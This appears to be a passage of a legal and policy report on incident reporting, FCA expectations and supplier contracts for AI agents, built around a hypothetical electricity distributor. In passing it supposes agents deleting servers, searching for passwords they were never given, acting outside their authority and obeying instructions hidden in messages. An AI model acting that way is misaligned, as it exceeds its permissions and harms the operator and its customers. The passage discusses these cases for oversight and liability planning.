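| US | Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) | Reporting duties not yet in force | Report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 | All agents for now; later, perhaps an authorised agent's mistakes |
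| US | Securities and defence-contract rules | Binding | Disclose or report incidents within days | The company has neither publicly traded shares nor relevant defence contracts |
| UK | Financial rules | Binding | Keep senior managers accountable, withstand disruption, oversee suppliers | Financial regulators don't supervise the company |
| US | OCC framework; October 2026 incident practices | Advice | None | Not applicable |
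| Five Eyes countries | *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | Advice | None | Not applicable |

According to a legal update on Mondaq, the Five Eyes guidance is not legally binding but may influence regulators' expectations and industry standards.

In the EU, NIS2 covers medium-sized and large operators in sectors that include energy, water and health. An operator that learns of a significant incident must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and, in most cases, a final report within a month of that notification. The directive defines an incident by its effect on data or services, so accidents can qualify. If a patching agent wiped an EU distributor's billing servers by mistake, the company would probably have to report it, provided the disruption or financial loss was severe enough.

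DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, covers unplanned events at financial firms. At least once a year, firms must test systems that support critical or important functions, and a bank's payment agent could easily be part of such a system. The law firm Linklaters says that PSD2, the EU's payment services directive, also applies to payment firms that use AI.

The AI Act's high-risk category for critical infrastructure covers only AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. An agent that adjusted protective relays would probably qualify, but one that patches office laptops or pays suppliers probably would not. The Act's recitals also exclude components used only for cybersecurity. An agent can therefore have administrator rights over an electricity company's whole office network without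 being a high-risk system.

In the United States, CISA proposed its rule for carrying out CIRCIA in April 2024. It missed its September 2026 target for publishing the final version and sent it to the White House budget office for review on 1 October, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. The reporting duties don't apply until the final rule is published and takes effect, which is expected in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*. CISA estimated that the proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations.

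The 72 hours would start when a company reasonably believes that a covered incident has occurred. *US* (Poireault, 2026), a feature on the coming rules, also describes CISA's subpoena powers and a proposal to make companies keep records for two years.

Under the definition that National Law Review quotes, an incident must jeopardise information or a system "without lawful authority". A thief who uses the payment agent's token clearly lacks that authority. An agent that deletes the wrong database while doing its assigned job arguably has it, because the company gave it the right to delete. An agent that looks for a password it was never given falls between these cases. The company might therefore have to report the same lost database in one case but not in another, and its lawyers would need the agent's records to tell which case applied.

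Other US duties already apply. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* lists a 72-hour deadline for cleared defence contractors and a four-day deadline for publicly traded companies to disclose incidents to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The four days are business days, counted from when the company decides the incident is material. Some grid companies must also follow the NERC CIP standards.

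The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) doesn't plan extra regulations for AI and relies on its existing rules. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the main ones include the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, the rules on operational resilience and outsourcing, and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to seek good outcomes for retail customers. The FCA has also confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses, according to The Legal 500.

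In November 2026, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, began consulting on guidance about cyber risk. A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) explains that the guidance would create no new rules, but regulators intend to use it when they supervise firms and enforce existing rules. Boards would receive reports on topics including unpatched flaws, privileged access and suppliers' cyber risks.

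The UK regulators say they judge a senior manager's decisions by the circumstances at the time, so a dated record of what the manager knew and why she acted is valuable evidence. Such a record also matters when shutting down an agent, because revoking a shared service account could interrupt a service that customers depend on. A firm should decide in advance who may accept that disruption, and use the revocation drill to find out what else stops working.

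The example distributor is in the UK and isn't a financial firm, so the closest binding law is the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which implemented the directive that NIS2 replaced. The original version gives large electricity distributors 72 hours to report an incident that significantly affects the continuity of supply. A wiped billing server might not meet that test. A bill introduced in November 2025 proposed a broader test and a first notice within 24 hours, so the distributor should check the current text.

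### The FCA's notice of 24 November 2026

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that develop or deploy AI agents in financial services. CNA's *AI financial services trigger regulation warning from UK watchdog* reports that it appeared on the day Meta launched its personal agent Muse in the UK, although the FCA named no companies. The FCA is mainly concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions quickly and on a large scale.

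Senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to understand the risks of AI in their part of the business, according to Infosecurity Magazine. They must also oversee it effectively, with controls and escalation arrangements that suit the risks. The FCA expects firms to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have and can control the risks "in real time and in stress situations", but it doesn't prescribe a test. A timed revocation drill would be reasonable evidence of real-time control, and a manager who had never asked for one might struggle to show that she had taken reasonable steps.

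The firm and its senior managers remain fully accountable for an agent whether they build it or buy it from a supplier, and they must consider the resilience of their commercial partners as well as their own. Many firms may need to do more to meet these duties. The Legal 500 reports that in the 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 81% of respondents relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements for highly material third-party systems.

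A&O Shearman describes a case in which a senior manager relied on confirmations from a supplier that were partly statements of intent. The PRA found that the manager had not taken reasonable steps. A letter promising that a supplier "will test every new version" would have the same weakness, because it states only what the supplier intends to do.

The notice also covers payments that customers' agents send to a firm. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that firms should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help. They should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs or that come from a digital wallet an agent controls, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so. The FCA neither bans such payments nor requires firms to accept them.

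Existing payment rules make that decision harder. The law firm Pinsent Masons argues that the UK's authentication requirements were written for payments that people initiate and suit autonomous agents poorly, and that clear rules are needed on who bears a loss. In separate advice to consumers, the FCA describes several ways to authorise an agent, including approving each transaction and setting limits in advance, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). On 30 November, the FCA followed the notice with examples of good and poor practice and again called for clear limits on agents (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*).

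If a firm breaks the existing rules, the FCA can fine it, censure it publicly, bring a prosecution or ban individuals from regulated work. It can also intervene when a company offers regulated services without authorisation, even if the company calls itself a technology provider. Services that may need authorisation include payments, credit broking and financial advice. An agent can gain these functions after launch, so the FCA plans to keep assessing how these products change.

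Most of this does not apply to the distributor, because it is paying its own bills, not providing a financial service. But its bank is regulated and may refuse payments released by an agent. The distributor's broker program uses the company's ordinary bank credentials, so the bank might not know that an agent is involved. Before the agent starts releasing payments, the distributor should tell its bank and get a written answer on whether the bank accepts them and who bears the loss if one is wrong.

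### What contracts with model suppliers must settle

A contract needs to define a change broadly, because a supplier can alter an agent's behaviour without releasing a new model. The distributor wants 30 days' notice of new versions. That notice should also cover changes to filters, default settings and subcontractors, and the date the supplier will retire the current version. Mayer Brown recommends that any expansion of an agent's access, connections or autonomy go through a formal change process, and that the contract state exactly when the agent must stop and ask a person.

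Access to logs is of little use if the supplier can delay it indefinitely. The contract could require the supplier to hand over complete prompts, tool calls and model versions within 24 hours of a request, and to keep them for a year even if the contract ends sooner (both figures are assumed). It should also let the distributor share the records with investigators and regulators. Mondaq advises companies preparing for CIRCIA to review their supplier arrangements because a company can't report facts that only its supplier holds.

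A supplier that promises to report "confirmed breaches" may take weeks to confirm one. OpenAI knew about the Medicare intrusion for at least 29 days before it notified Services Australia. The distributor should ask for notice within 24 hours of a reasonable suspicion, sent to a contact who can act on it. A&O Shearman notes that a supplier under attack may give every customer the same holding statement, so the contract should require the notice to list the affected accounts, the times and the credentials to revoke.

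Mayer Brown suggests a compromise in which the supplier must report every action an agent takes outside its authority but owes compensation only for material breaches. The distributor then learns about near-misses without exposing the supplier to a claim for each one.

Liability is likely to be the hardest term to negotiate. Suppose the distributor pays £60,000 a year for the patching agent, and the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees. If the agent causes £2 million of damage, the distributor can recover at most 3% of it. The parties also need to decide who pays when an agent follows an instruction hidden in a message. The supplier could blame the distributor for letting the agent read the message, and the distributor could blame the supplier because its model followed the instruction.

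A better liability clause can recover more money, but a regulated firm still answers to its regulator for the failure. An operator that can't negotiate a higher limit can buy insurance, if an insurer will cover the agent, or restrict the agent until its worst plausible loss is affordable. At £5,000 a day, the payment agent would take 12 days to lose £60,000, while the patching agent could do that much damage in one night with its original access to 300 servers.
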